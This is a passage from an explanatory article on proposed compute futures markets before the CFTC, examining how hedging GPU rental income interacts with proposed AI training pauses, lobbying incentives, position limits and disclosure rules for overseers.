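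Others think AI is already advancing too fast. In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for a worldwide halt, enforced through control of AI chips. Neither the letter nor the book discusses compute futures, but anyone who accepts their reasoning should see cheaper finance for chips as a drawback.

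That objection has had little part in the debate over listing. Press coverage of the more than 100 responses to the CFTC has concentrated on companies and industry groups, such as Ornn and the Hyperliquid Policy Center, and has not featured any lawmaker's submission. Better Markets, a public-interest group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has objected to a related kind of product. In its *24/7 Futures Trading and Perpetual Oil Futures* (2026), Benjamin Schiffrin warned that perpetual futures on commodities such as oil, and round-the-clock trading, would harm private individuals. This concern would apply to Architect's planned perpetual contracts on compute, but it is unrelated to the pace of AI development.

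The CFTC asked whether listing futures would change how providers allocate capacity among customers, but not whether AI would develop faster or whether that would be desirable. The legal test for a new contract concerns manipulation, not the effects of the industry that uses it.

### Pauses and strict rules

Futures could make a pause in training easier for chip owners to accept. Suppose a neocloud with 1,000 chips has sold futures at $2.50 per GPU-hour for the next four months, covering 2.92 million GPU-hours. The government then orders an unexpected pause, the rent falls to $2.00 and 30 per cent of the neocloud's chips stand idle. Its income drops from $7.3 million to $4.1 million. Its futures gain $1.5 million, just under half of the loss, because they make up for the lower rent but not for the idle hours.

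A developer that had bought futures would be worse off if a pause stopped it from using the chips, because it would lose money on the contracts without saving any on rent. The largest laboratories would probably hold few such contracts, so the losses would fall mainly on smaller developers and speculators.

These arguments are based on how the contracts work and are untested in an actual pause. The protection would be weaker if traders saw the pause coming, because futures prices would fall before many neoclouds had sold contracts.

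Speculators with large positions would have a new reason to lobby. Buyers of futures would want to prevent a pause, and sellers would profit from one. Although their gains and losses cancel out, their lobbying may not, because a single fund with a large position has more reason to hire lobbyists than hundreds of firms with small ones.

The sums would be small at first. If open interest were 5,000 contracts and rents fell by $1, buyers would lose $3.65 million to sellers. In a market a hundred times larger, they would lose $365 million. Investors in AI companies have far more at stake, as the fall in Nvidia's shares after R1's release showed. They therefore already have a much stronger reason to oppose strict rules than futures traders would.

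### Position limits and disclosure duties

Position limits would do little to slow the building of data centres. Exchanges commonly exempt genuine hedgers, so a neocloud could still hedge its rental income. The limits would mainly restrict speculators, who buy the futures that neoclouds want to sell, and having fewer buyers would make hedging more expensive. Position limits are more useful for preventing manipulation and for keeping any one trader from having a very large stake in a policy decision. Xing recommends them to restrain companies with market power. A milder tool is an accountability level, above which the exchange can ask a trader to explain its position and bar the trader from increasing it.

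Disclosure rules could give overseers information in return for the cheaper finance that hedging allows. Xing suggests requiring fair disclosure of information that could move token prices, which might include a provider's spare capacity. According to EconoTimes, the Hyperliquid Policy Center asked only for disclosures that help traders, including the index's method, the settlement rules and examples of what funding payments cost in dollars. An exchange could also require disclosure from hedgers that want an exemption from its position limits. A neocloud that wanted to sell more contracts than the limit would have to show how many chips it owned and how much of their time it had already rented out. The exchange could pass the totals to the CFTC, which could publish them without naming anyone.

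The CFTC can set the terms on which exchanges list contracts, but only to minimise market disruption and protect traders. It could probably justify requiring capacity data by arguing that the settlement price depends on it. Requiring neoclouds to report which customers are training large models would be harder to defend, so AI overseers would probably need Congress to mandate it. Any reporting requirement would also have to be light enough that neoclouds didn't switch to private forwards, which would provide the same insurance without a public price.
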